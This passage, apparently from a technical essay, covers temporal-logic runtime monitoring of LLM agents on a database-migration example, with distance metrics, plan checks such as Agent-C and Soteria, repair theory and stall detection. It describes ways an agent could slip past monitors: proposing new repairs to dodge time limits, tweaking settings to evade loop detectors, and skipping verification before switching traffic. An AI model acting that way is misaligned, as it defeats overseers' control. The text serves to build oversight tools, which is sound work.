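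- The distance between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a distance of about 10 and fell to nearly random guessing, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, even the strongest models got worse as the distance grew.
- The number of rules to check at once ranged from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as the number rose, and with complex rules this was true of the strongest models as well.
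- The number of things described at each step also increased. The strongest models coped with this under the simple rule but not under the complex one.

Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula reliably helped. The models had to answer without external tools, so the tests do not measure how well they would do if they could write a program to check the trace.

An automaton ends up in the same state whether a backup and a switch are five steps apart or 5,000. The records task has a simple enough structure that a strong model could probably track it unaided. But tracking three regions and checking a company's standing rules as well would be closer to the cases in which strong models made mistakes.

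Alamdari and colleagues also prove that TRAC is sound. If it reports "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof assumes a labeller that never emits a wrong event or misses a relevant one. The measured labelling accuracy, especially in the truck setting, shows how far short of that assumption a real monitor can fall. A fuller version of TRAC also intervenes when it predicts a violation.

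*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a less favourable result for temporal monitoring, from an offline comparison on existing security benchmarks. General temporal rules gave the same verdicts on recorded attacks as a list of forbidden keywords would have. The recordings mostly lacked approvals, times and changes of state, so the monitor had no sequence of events to track. The settings used to test TRAC, by contrast, had ordering rules and logs detailed enough to check them.

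### Distance to completion

In the run above, the verdict stays the same from step 1 to step 7. An overseer who saw only "currently violated" would not know that the agent had passed three milestones. The distance to completion provides this information. In its simplest form, it is the smallest number of transitions from the current state to an accepting one. The backward search that finds the trap can also calculate the distances, giving 0 to accepting states, 1 to states one transition away, and so on. States that the search never reaches have no distance.

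| State | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to completion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | none |

The distance is 4 when the run starts and 3 after the backup. It stays at 3 through both crashes and the export, then falls to 2, 1 and 0 as the copy, the verification and the switch finish.

The monitor has to calculate this distance from the automaton for the whole task. If it runs the four parts of the formula as separate automata and adds up their distances, the total at the start is only 1, because the three ordering rules are already satisfied and F s needs one event. Adding distances does work across the separate automata for different regions, because each region has its own events. With three regions, the total distance at the start is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

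### Transitions that cannot happen

The table of distances assumes that each step in the records task has at most one event, but LTLf does not require this. A step with all four events at once would satisfy the whole formula, because ¬c W b allows c to happen at the same step as b, and the other two ordering rules work in the same way. A compiler given only the formula therefore includes a direct transition from q0 to q4. Every unfinished state is then one transition from completion, so the overseer can no longer use the distance to measure progress.

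*Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Kantaros, 2022) solves the same problem for mobile robots. An automaton for a robot's task may contain transitions that require the robot to be in two places at once. The method removes these, then finds the fewest remaining transitions needed to reach acceptance. While learning the task, the robot uses this number to try actions that are likely to bring it closer to the goal. For the records task, removing every transition with two or more events gives the distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

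A monitor can also remove transitions that become impossible during the run. If the old database is gone and no usable backup exists, the agent can no longer make a copy. Once the monitor removes the transitions labelled c, no path leads from q1 to q4, and the verdict changes to "permanently violated". This corrects the false reassurance described earlier, but only if the monitor's information is accurate. If the monitor treated the old database as gone when it was only offline for maintenance, it would report a permanent violation even though the agent could finish the task the next morning.

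### Weights and task progression

Some transitions may deserve more weight than others. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted distance that Bruno Lacerda and colleagues introduced in 2019 for planning the work of service robots. For a state q, the distance d(q) is:

- 0, if q is an accepting state
- the smallest value of d(q′) + h(q, q′) over all the next states q′, if q can reach an accepting state
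- the number of events multiplied by the number of states, if it cannot

The weight h(q, q′) is log₂(N / n), where N is the number of possible labels for a step and n is the number of those labels that move the automaton from q to q′. A transition that fewer labels can cause gets a higher weight, on the assumption that it is harder to achieve.

With four events and no limit on how many can occur together, a step has 2⁴ = 16 possible labels. Only one of them takes the records automaton straight from q0 to q4, so that transition has a weight of log₂ 16 = 4. The distances are therefore 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 even with the shortcut left in. The trap state has a distance of 4 × 6 = 24. A learning program needs this number, but an overseer should see "none", because 24 suggests that the task is far from complete but can still be completed.

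If the monitor allows at most one event per step, only five labels are possible: b, c, v, s and no event. Each milestone then has a weight of log₂ 5, or about 2.3, and the distance at the start is 9.3. The order of the states stays the same. The weights differ if the overseer accepts a snapshot from the hosting company in place of the backup. There are then six possible labels, and two of them lead out of q0, so the first milestone has a weight of about 1.6 and each of the others about 2.6. The weights depend on how many events would count, not on how long a backup or a snapshot takes.

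Lacerda and colleagues also defined the "task progression" of a transition as the amount by which it reduces the distance. The value is zero if the distance does not fall or if the automaton could later return to the state it left. Without this second condition, a robot could collect unlimited reward by going back and forth between two states. Despite the similar name, task progression is unrelated to the rewriting of formulas.

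With the original records formula and a weight of 1 per transition, each of the four milestones has a task progression of 1. With the longer formula, a second copy moves the automaton from "verified" back to "copied", so these two states form a loop. The first verification then has a task progression of 0, and a perfect run has a total of 3 instead of 4. Giving no credit for moves within a loop is a sensible precaution for training a robot, but it would mislead an overseer who read the total as the number of milestones passed. For monitoring, reporting the current distance is simpler.

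### The status of each part

The distance is a single number, so it does not show which parts of the specification the agent has fulfilled. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, propose keeping a separate status for every part of the formula, down to the individual events. A part is "true" if it will hold however the run continues, "false" if it will fail however the run continues, and "open" otherwise. For the records task, the main parts would have these values:

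| Trace so far | ¬c W b | ¬v W c | ¬s W v | F s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | true | open | open | open |
| b, c | true | true | open | open |
| b, c, v | true | true | true | open |
| b, c, s | true | true | false | true |

In the last row of the table, the automaton is in the trap state because the agent switched the traffic as asked but had not verified the copy.

The method also records the order in which the values changed. In Brindise and colleagues' main example, an agent must collect two keys in either order. Two runs that collect the keys in different orders produce different histories, even though both complete the task. The researchers developed this to help learning programs try a wider variety of solutions. An overseer could use it to compare a repaired run with earlier ones.

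The extra detail takes more computation because the method updates the values for all earlier steps each time a new step arrives. The amount of computation can therefore grow with the square of the trace's length. The method can also leave a contradiction "open" because it does not use a solver. After the traffic freeze, for example, F s and G ¬s would both stay open, and so would the combination of the two. Brindise and colleagues prove that the method's true and false values are correct, but leave full experiments for later work.

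### Distance and effort

A distance of 2 does not mean that half the work is left. Suppose past migrations took one hour to back up the records, 20 hours to copy them, six to verify the copy and half an hour to switch traffic. After the backup, the agent has passed one of four milestones but done less than 4% of the work by time. If the monitor uses these hours as weights, the distances become:

| State | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 |
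|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected hours left | 27.5 | 26.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second row is more useful for planning, but the hours come from runs that used the original tool. A repaired plan that copies the records in small batches may take much longer.

Kwon and colleagues show how a distance that ignores difficulty can mislead a learning program. In their example, a robot on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag within 25 steps. If it goes to the blue flag first, it arrives in ten steps but cannot reach the orange one in time. If it goes to the orange flag first, it arrives in 16 steps and needs only four more to finish. Each flag reduces the distance by 1, and the program values early rewards more than late ones, so the blue-first route scores 0.39, while the orange-first route, which completes the task, scores only 0.34.

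They solve this by updating the distances during training. If the robot rarely finishes the task, the program adds a large amount to the distance of every state except those closer to completion than any the robot's best policy has reached. In the example, the program adds 100, so collecting the second flag now reduces the distance by 101. The second route then scores 13.85, while the first still scores 0.39. In four kinds of simulated task, agents trained this way generally learned faster than those trained with earlier reward-machine methods.

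A company that moves its records only once has no series of attempts to base such updates on. It can still avoid the underlying mistake of preferring the repair that reaches its next milestone soonest. A repair may look better for a day because it quickly produces a copy, then get stuck because the comparison script cannot read the copy's format.

### Progress within one state

The agent may spend most of a run in a single state. During a 20-hour copy, the automaton stays in q1 and the distance stays at 3, whether the agent has loaded 90% of the records or none.

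*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li, Klassen and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in training robots. An event such as "the robot has picked up the block" almost never happens by chance, so a reward for reaching the next state gives an untrained robot nothing to learn from. The researchers used recorded runs to train two kinds of estimate for each event, one of whether it holds now and one of how close the robot is to making it true. To value the robot's current position, their method estimates how close the robot is to triggering each transition out of the current state, combines each estimate with a rough value for the state that transition leads to, and takes the best result.

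This method used 350 labelled recordings of a simulated robot arm to train robots to perform tasks that never appeared in the recordings. Methods that did not build up tasks from separately learned events failed. These results concern training. An estimate learned from old runs could be wrong about a repair that uses an unfamiliar approach.

For the records task, the monitor can count the records that have arrived and subtract that fraction of the total from the distance. If 62% have arrived, it can subtract 0.62 from the distance of 3 and report 2.38. It should count distinct records, or an agent that loads the same file repeatedly will appear to be making progress. If the count stops rising for a long time, a time limit on the state can alert the overseer.

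### When a good repair raises the distance

A repair can be right even when it increases the distance to completion. The simplest case is under the longer formula, when the agent makes a second copy because customers have added records since the first. The distance then rises from 1 to 2. Switching without the second copy would have reduced it to 0, but the new database would have lacked the latest records.

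A change of method can have the same effect. Suppose the overseer allows the agent to export customer records to files, on condition that it removes the files before the task ends. This adds G (e → F r) to the formula, where e means that records are exported to files and r means that the files are removed. When the copying tool fails, the agent is in the "backed up" state and has three milestones left. Exporting the records adds a fourth, removing the files, so the distance goes from 3 to 4. The agent has done what the overseer allowed, and it can reach all four remaining milestones. The original route had fewer milestones left, but it depended on a tool that did not work.

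Progress within a state can fall too. If the original tool had loaded 40% of the records before it crashed, the agent might empty the new database and start again to avoid duplicates, which would raise the distance from 2.6 to 3. A monitor can report each increase with the event or change in the count that caused it, so the overseer can see whether the agent has lost work, taken on a new obligation or corrected an earlier mistake.

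## Checking a repaired plan before it runs

Once an agent has switched traffic to an unverified copy, the monitor can only report the mistake. To catch it earlier, the monitor can run the repaired plan through the automaton before the agent carries it out. This requires predicting the events that each step will cause.

### The check and four repairs

The check has five steps:

1. Start in the automaton's current state, so that finished milestones count.
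2. For each step of the repaired plan, feed in the events the step should cause.
3. If the automaton enters the trap state, reject the plan and report which step led there.
4. At the end of the plan, look at the automaton's state. If it is accepting, the plan completes the approved task. If not, report what remains of the formula.
5. Add up the cost of the steps.

When the copying tool fails in the records task, the automaton is in q1 ("backed up"), and the original plan had 26.5 hours left to run. Suppose the agent considers four repairs:

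- **Export:** write the records to files (8 hours), load them into the new database (16), compare the databases (6) and switch traffic (0.5).
- **Rerun:** run the copying tool again until it works, then compare and switch.
- **Restore:** load the backup into the new database (10 hours) and switch traffic without comparing anything.
- **Framework:** write a new copying framework (120 hours), copy the records with it (20), then compare and switch.

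| Repair | Predicted events | Final state | Hours | Constraint-only check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | c, v, s | q4 (done) | 30.5 | passes | completes the task |
| Rerun | none, if the tool keeps crashing | q1 | no limit | passes | never arrives |
| Restore | c, s | trap | 10.5 | fails | breaks the approved order |
| Framework | c, v, s | q4 (done) | 146.5 | passes | completes the task at almost five times the cost of exporting |

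Checking only the constraints passes three of the four repairs, including the rerun, which never finishes. The full check also separates the rerun from the two repairs that reach "done". Those two pass through the same states, so the automaton can't distinguish them, and the hours needed to compare them have to come from the plan. The framework might be worth building for a company with 50 databases to move, but this overseer approved moving only one. Restoring the backup is by far the fastest option, so an agent that looked only at time would choose it.

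*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that works much like the constraint-only check. Agent-C examines each tool call as the language model generates it. A solver looks for a way to continue the run after the proposed call that would satisfy all the rules. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. In customer-service tests, this raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every rule from 77.4% to 100%, and the share it completed while following the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%.

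Agent-C checks only whether the automaton's next state is the trap. The continuation has to be logically possible, but Agent-C can't judge whether it will happen because it has no plan or model of the tools. Another run of the broken copying tool would always pass, because c, v and s could still follow. Agent-C's rules can include obligations, such as closing every file that the agent opens, but it enforces them only when the agent tries to end the session. Agent-C would also let the agent spend ten hours restoring the backup and only then block the switch.

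### Branches, loops and Soteria

A repaired plan often contains conditions, such as "if the comparison finds mismatches, copy those records again". The checker has to follow every branch and record each pair of plan step and automaton state it reaches. With 20 plan steps and six automaton states, there are at most 120 pairs, so the search always ends. If a path returns to a pair it has already visited, the plan contains a loop that the agent could repeat forever without advancing the task.

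The plan "Rerun the tool until it works" has one branch that reaches "done" and one that loops. A checker that requires only one successful branch would accept this plan, so the checker should require every branch to end. "Rerun the tool at most twice, then export the records" passes this stricter test.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, apply a check of this kind to language-model agents. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and an automated program verifier called Dafny examines the plan before the agent calls any tool. Dafny checks three things:

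- Every tool call has valid inputs.
- The plan cannot get stuck partway.
- Every path obeys the company's rules, including rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it.

If a check fails, the agent gets the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent sees the rest of its plan as a flowchart.

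Soteria rejects every plan that contains a loop, so a plan that reruns endlessly fails the check. But its test for getting stuck doesn't ensure that a plan finishes the task, because a plan can pass even if it ends in a "halting" state such as "cancellation not permitted". The agent's own planner also sets which end states count as success. To use Soteria for the records task, a writer would have to add the approved milestones to the rules.

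He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no rule violations. This is not very surprising, because the monitor enforces the same formulas the researchers used for scoring, and they corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. The gains in completed work are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best competing system. The advantage was less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs with only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and its closest competitor 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

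He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with no check | 44% | 32% |
| With verification before the run | 46% | 32% |
| With ready-made plans for common procedures | 50% | 38% |
| With the monitor during the run | 60% | 62% |

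Verification alone made little difference, and the largest gain came from the monitor. An agent can depart from a verified plan, so the run still needs monitoring.

Having a plan seemed to help agents finish. Without Soteria, Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one. In one case it made 11 calls to look up a customer, an order and some products, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, it made the change in every such task.

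### Combining the task with a model of the environment

The basic check accepts the agent's predictions without checking them. If a plan loads files before it has exported any, and the agent still predicts c, the automaton moves to "copied". To catch this error, the checker needs a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. A simple model of the records task has three situations, in which the records are only in the old database ("old"), also in export files ("files"), or in the new database ("new").

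Each state of the product automaton pairs a situation in the environment with a state of the task automaton, such as ⟨files, q1⟩, so three situations and six task states give 18 pairs. There is a transition from one pair to another if some action makes that change in the environment and causes events that make the matching change in the task automaton. Any path to a pair containing q4 is a plan that is possible in the model and completes the task. If each transition is labeled with the hours it takes, a standard shortest-path search finds the plan that takes the fewest hours.

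Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas (2013), in *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces*, use this construction for robots with incomplete maps. When the robot discovers a wall or other obstacle, the program deletes the corresponding transitions from the product but never changes the task formula. They prove that the current plan remains valid exactly when it uses none of the deleted transitions. Otherwise, the program looks for a "bridge" from the point just before the break to any later point on the old plan. It searches for a route to a different accepting state only if no bridge exists.

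In the records task, the original plan was ⟨old, q1⟩ → ⟨new, q2⟩ → ⟨new, q3⟩ → ⟨new, q4⟩. The crash deletes the first transition. Exporting the records provides a bridge, ⟨old, q1⟩ → ⟨files, q1⟩ → ⟨new, q2⟩, which takes 24 hours instead of 20, and the rest of the plan is unchanged. Restoring the backup and switching ends in ⟨new, trap⟩, so the search would never return it.

In one simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot had to keep visiting three corners of a 6 × 6 grid while avoiding obstacles. The product had 144 states. The first batch of discoveries removed 324 transitions, but the program repaired the plan with only ten bridge searches. In a second simulation, two of the updates each removed 32 transitions that the plan didn't use, so the robot kept following it. However, the program can use only the actions in its model. If nobody had listed exporting to files as an action, it would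 not have found that bridge.

Other researchers have extended this approach. In *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (2013), Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues handle newly found obstacles without repeating the calculations that depend on the formula. In *Distributed Plan Reconfiguration via Knowledge Transfer in Multi-agent Systems*, Guo and Dimarogonas have several robots share what they learn, and each then checks and revises its own plan. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023) covers tasks written in LTLf. It assumes the robot makes no errors about anything within sensor range, which an agent reading logs can't count on.

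Sometimes no repair can complete the task as written. *LTL-D* (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures that replanning can fix from those that require relaxing the task. *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems* (Guo and Dimarogonas) balances a plan's efficiency against how closely it follows the original specification. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2020) always enforces hard constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, and violates soft ones as little as possible.

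These methods help find the closest achievable alternative, but only the overseer can approve it. If the agent could treat verification as a soft constraint, restoring the backup and switching without it would become an acceptable compromise.

### The environment as an opponent

A path through the product shows that the plan works if every step turns out as hoped. A stricter test is whether the agent can finish the task whatever the environment does. This test treats the agent and the environment as players in a game where the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses one of that action's possible results.

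For a task that ends, a program can solve the game by working backwards. It first marks the accepting states. Then it marks every state in which the agent has an action whose possible results are all marked states, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the current state is marked, the agent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to complete the task whatever the response.

Suppose customers can add records to the old database at any time. In the worst case, a new record arrives during every comparison, so the databases never match and v never occurs. The export repair therefore has a path to "done" but is not a winning strategy. The repair becomes a winning strategy, at least against new records, if the agent first makes the old database read-only, then copies the latest additions and compares the two databases.

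The game can also be too pessimistic. If the environment is allowed to make every load fail, no repair wins. The writer has to rule this out with an assumption, such as "a load never fails more than twice in a row", and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to check a language model's proposed repairs to a robot's program. In the main example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table, and must never bring an empty cup into a certain area. Its program assumes that the cup can become empty only while it is on a table. This assumption fails when the cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that area.

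INPROVF describes the situation, the task and the broken assumption to the language model in plain English. The model proposes new skills, each with a starting condition and a result. A program then checks whether the robot can win the game with these skills. If the robot can't, the program works out how the environment could prevent it from winning, and the language model gets an explanation and tries again. In the cup example, the repair is to drive back, put the cup on the loading table, wait for someone to refill it and carry on.

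Meng and colleagues tried the system on 12 broken assumptions. Their previous method used only formal methods to search for new skills and could not handle large problems. Letting a language model suggest unusual repairs, but not approve them, makes sense for software agents too. The guarantee still holds only if the model of the environment matches the real world, so a skill that works in the game can fail on the factory floor. MENTOR, which advises agents after an alarm, also uses a game.

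### The chance of completion

Most repairs could fail but don't face an opponent, so the overseer may want the probability that the repaired plan will complete the task. Suppose the export and load together have a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the comparison then has a 0.95 chance of finding no mismatches, and the switch then has a 0.99 chance of succeeding. The chance of completion is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85.

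If the agent can repeat a failed load once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the load's chance of success rises to 0.99 and the total to about 0.93. If the same fault would stop both attempts, the total stays at 0.85. When the agent has several actions to choose from at each stage, a program can attach probabilities to the transitions of the product and select the actions most likely to reach an accepting state. Guo and colleagues mention this method as an alternative to their own.

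The check should report the chance of entering the trap separately from the chance of completion. The export plan has an 85% chance of completion, and the agent can probably recover from the failures in the remaining 15%, because the old database is intact and still serving customers. Another plan might have the same 85% chance of completion but a 15% chance of sending customers to an unverified copy. The overseer would have good reason to treat these plans differently.

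### Predictions from a model that has just been wrong

All these answers depend on predicted events, and the original plan failed because the agent wrongly predicted that the copying tool would produce c. The tool crashed instead. The same agent often predicts what the repair will do. If it expects the next rerun to succeed, the basic check will feed in c, v and s and accept a plan that may never finish.

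Repeated failures should lower the predicted chance of success. Suppose half of such crashes have a temporary cause, and each rerun then works 80% of the time. The other half have a permanent cause, and every rerun fails. After the first crash, a rerun has a 40% chance of success. The chance falls to 13% after a second crash and 3% after a third. An agent that reruns the tool forever will finish only half the time.

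The failure can also be a reason to lower the estimates for steps that look unrelated. If a corrupted record in the old database caused the crash, the export may stop at the same record. The 0.9 estimate for the export would then be too high, even if it was reasonable before the crash.

Small errors add up as well. If the agent overestimates each of the three chances by five percentage points, the true chance of completion is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.94, or about 0.72. Choosing among many repairs makes this worse, because the repair with the best predicted result is often one the agent was too optimistic about.

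The company can reduce these risks by taking predictions from somewhere other than the agent. Soteria uses written contracts that state what each tool requires and what it will produce. Its creators, He and colleagues, generate the contracts with a language model and then review them by hand. They acknowledge that their verification is valid only if the tools behave as the contracts describe. If a tool's result contradicts its contract during a run, Soteria stops, because the earlier verification is no longer reliable.

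A small trial can also provide evidence. Exporting and loading a thousand records takes minutes and would expose most format errors, though it could miss a single corrupted record. The plan should also put steps that are hard to undo, such as the switch, as late as possible. Once the repaired plan is running, the monitor can replace predictions with observed events and repeat the check after each milestone.

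### Changed actions and task progress

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that Fox and colleagues borrowed the term "stability" from control theory to describe how close a repaired plan is to the original. They measure it by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, so a lower count means a more stable repair.

For the records task, the remaining actions in the original plan were copy, compare and switch. The rerun repair has the same three actions, so its distance from the original is 0. The export repair drops the copy and adds an export and a load, for a distance of 3. The restore repair drops the copy and the comparison and adds a restore, so its distance is also 3. This measure ranks the rerun repair best even though it may never finish, and it gives the export repair, which is good, the same score as the restore repair, which leads into the trap.

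In the automaton, by contrast, the original plan and the export repair make the same progress, even though they share only two actions.

When two repairs both complete the task at similar cost, stability is still useful for choosing between them because the more stable repair leaves the overseer less to review. Tewari reports that in one set of logistics problems from the experiments of Fox and colleagues, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning from scratch changed 66.0%.

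### Repair, replan or abandon

Tewari's theory puts a price on changing the plan and uses it to decide when an agent should repair, replan or give up. It compares three payoffs:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n
- Replan: V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n
- Abandon: W

Here V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and W is the value of abandoning the task. The damage d is the share of the n remaining actions that the failure affects. Δ(d) is the quality lost by repairing the old plan, and c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for producing the repaired plan and the new one. The values δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much each option changes the plan per action, and σ is the penalty for each unit of change.

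Repair becomes less attractive as the damage spreads, while the value of replanning or abandoning the task stays the same. The best policy is therefore to repair the plan when the damage is below a certain threshold, and otherwise to replan or abandon the task, whichever is worth more.

In Tewari's standard numerical example, the plan has 30 remaining actions and completing it is worth 40 units. If there is no penalty for changing the plan, the agent should replan once the damage reaches about 32% of the actions. With a penalty of 0.25 units per change, the threshold rises to about 65%. With a penalty above about 0.67 units, repair is better than replanning however far the damage spreads.

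Tewari points out that a failed action does less damage than it appears to when another action has the same effect. The automaton can help identify such substitutes. In the records task, the failed copy appears to affect all three remaining steps, but exporting and loading the files also produces c, so the comparison and the switch can stay and only the copy has to be replaced.

Several other results bear on overseers:

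- If planning becomes almost free, as it may with language models, and changes carry no price, the agent should replan at nearly every disturbance. An overseer who has to review each new plan would bear a cost that the agent ignores.
- If every revision requires the same fixed review, however small the change, that cost applies equally to repair and replanning and can't favour either. It does make abandonment more attractive.
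- If each repair makes the plan harder to maintain, the agent should eventually stop patching and start again.
- Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. A short test of why the copying tool crashed is useful if the agent would fix a simple fault but export the records otherwise.

The theory has not been tested on real agents. Tewari checked the mathematics by computer but did not fit any of the model's values to data. The company has to choose some of these values itself, such as the price of a change.

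The payoffs are also correct only if a finished plan delivers what the overseer wanted. A plan that restores the backup and switches traffic is fast and changes few actions, so it could score well if the agent wrongly counted it as completing the task. The agent should therefore run the automaton check first and compare payoffs only for the plans that reach "done".

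## Detecting repairs that stall or turn to other work

A repaired plan can pass every check and still make no progress when it runs. The agent may repeat a step that keeps failing, or take up work that has little to do with the approved task. In both cases the automaton can stay in one state for far too long, and the monitor needs a way to decide when it has.

### Why "eventually" needs a limit

While an agent reruns a broken copying tool, the verdict on the records task is "currently violated", as it is when work is progressing normally. The verdict never becomes permanent, because the next rerun might succeed and v and s might follow. In LTLf, F s fails if the trace ends without s, but the trace never ends if the agent retries forever.

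If a closed and fully predictable system reached exactly the same complete state twice, it would repeat the same loop forever, and a monitor could prove that the good event would never happen. In an agent's work, a repeated situation is only evidence of a stall, because the model chooses its actions partly at random and the databases, the network and the clock keep changing around it.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that "something good will happen within a certain time" has many characteristics of a safety property, because time moves on whatever the system does. An alarm for stalls therefore needs a limit that the original formula lacks. This can be a deadline for the whole task, a limit on the time, steps or money spent in each state, or a minimum reduction in the distance to completion over some period.

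If a late result would be worthless, the deadline belongs in the formula. Let t be the event "Friday midnight has passed". Adding ¬t W s forbids t from occurring before the switch, so a missed deadline puts the automaton in the trap. More often, the overseer would still want the records moved on Saturday and only wants to know about the delay. In that case, a separate timer should raise an alarm without changing the automaton's verdict. A separate counter is also simpler for limiting steps, because building a 500-step limit for each of the four unfinished states into the automaton would take 2,000 live states.

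The monitor checks only the limits written into its specification. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a simulated medical evacuation that had all the required clearances but took too long. One monitoring engine flagged the run. Another correctly did not, because the researchers had given it a property that did not mention time.

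Limits set outside the agents already end many failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In one part of the benchmark data, the surrounding program ended nearly half of the runs without any agent deciding to stop.

### Setting a budget for each state

Suppose the company has timed many healthy migrations and sets the limit for each state at the 95th percentile, the time that 95% of those runs stayed within. This sounds cautious, but a run has to pass through four unfinished states. If the delays are independent, the chance that a healthy run stays within all four limits is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. About 18.5% of healthy runs will therefore raise a false alarm. To hold that figure to 5%, each state may have a false-alarm rate of only 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3%. With three regions there are twelve limits to exceed, and the rates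 grow accordingly:

| Healthy runs that exceed the limit in any one state | False alarms per run, four states | False alarms per run, twelve states |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 46% |
| 1.3% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.43% | 1.7% | 5% |

Delays are rarely independent. A slow network holds up the backup, the copy and the comparison, so the same few runs tend to exceed several limits. If 5% of runs exceed the limit in each of four states, the share that exceeds at least one limit is between 5%, if the same runs exceed every limit, and 20%, if no run exceeds more than one. A company that doesn't know how the delays are related can use 1.25% per state, which keeps the total at or below 5%.

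The false-alarm rate determines how much an overseer can trust an alarm. Suppose ten runs in a hundred stall and all ten eventually exceed a limit. If the limits are set at the 95th percentile, the 90 healthy runs add about 17 false alarms, so fewer than four alarms in ten are real. If the limits are raised so that only 5% of healthy runs set off an alarm, those runs add four or five, and about seven alarms in ten are real. Higher limits also delay the real alarms. If the copying limit has to rise from 26 hours to 31, the company learns of each stalled copy five hours later.

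Such strict limits also need a lot of data. Among 100 past migrations, only one or two would exceed a limit set at 1.3%, too few to estimate the limit accurately. A company with a dozen past runs can't estimate it at all, and would do better to ask the overseer how long a delay they would tolerate without being told.

Past timings are less useful for setting time limits after a repair. The export repair needs about 24 hours to produce a finished copy, while the original tool needed 20, and the agent has already spent some time on the crashes. When a repaired plan passes its check, the monitor can set new limits from the plan's estimates. But an agent could then avoid ever exceeding a limit by proposing another repair whenever one approached. Each state therefore also needs a total time limit across all repairs, which only the overseer can raise.

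Limits on time and on steps catch different failures. A copy that runs in the background for 20 hours uses almost no steps, while an agent that retries without waiting can use hundreds in its first hour. A spending limit covers both the calls to the language model and the machines that wait for the model.

### Telling a stall from slow work

A time limit detects a stall only after the time has run out. The monitor can often detect one earlier from the rate at which records arrive in the new database. Suppose the copy has reached 62.4% and was at 62.0% four hours ago. At that rate, the remaining 37.6% will take 376 hours, so for the overseer's purposes the copy has stalled, even though records are still arriving. A count that has stopped rising is more ambiguous, because some databases load all the records first and then spend hours building indexes. Comparing the run with earlier ones at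 the same stage can help resolve this, as can querying the database to check whether the job is still active.

Repetition is another early sign. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied it with Jev, a fast model that picks each action from a list without reasoning about it first. Jev worked through text-based household tasks, a navigation game and a cooking game, with at most 100 actions per task. In the navigation game, it took the same action in the same situation three or more times in 64 of the 100 tasks. It solved only three of those 64 tasks, but all 36 of the others.

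Yu and colleagues count an action as a repeat only if the agent has already taken it in the same situation, since the same action can be useful again once the situation has changed. They describe the situation by features such as location and inventory, and leave out the step number and the growing history, which change even when the agent is repeating itself. For the records task, the description should include the automaton's state and the number of records that have arrived. An agent that checks every ten minutes whether the copy has finished then doesn't count as repeating itself while that number is rising.

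Their system, LoopRoute, allows the same pair to be executed twice. When Jev proposes it a third time, the system blocks the action and lets a larger language model choose up to two actions before Jev resumes. On 60 separate tasks, the standard threshold solved 53 with 833 requests to the larger model. Intervening one repeat earlier also solved 53 but needed 1,006 requests, while waiting for one more repeat solved only 47. These are small games, but intervening too late can evidently do more harm than intervening a little early.

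An agent that stops repeating an action does not necessarily resume progress on the task. In the navigation game, two simpler methods blocked repeated actions and made Jev choose others. They cut excess repeats from 5,462 to about 40 but solved only 62 tasks. LoopRoute, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the larger model, left 282 excess repeats and solved 97 tasks. An agent barred from running the copying tool twice with the same settings can change a harmless setting and crash again. A detector that compares commands will then report that the loop is gone, although the automaton is still in the "backed up" state. An agent can also stall because a monitor keeps blocking its actions without suggesting an alternative.

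### Finding unlimited loops before the run

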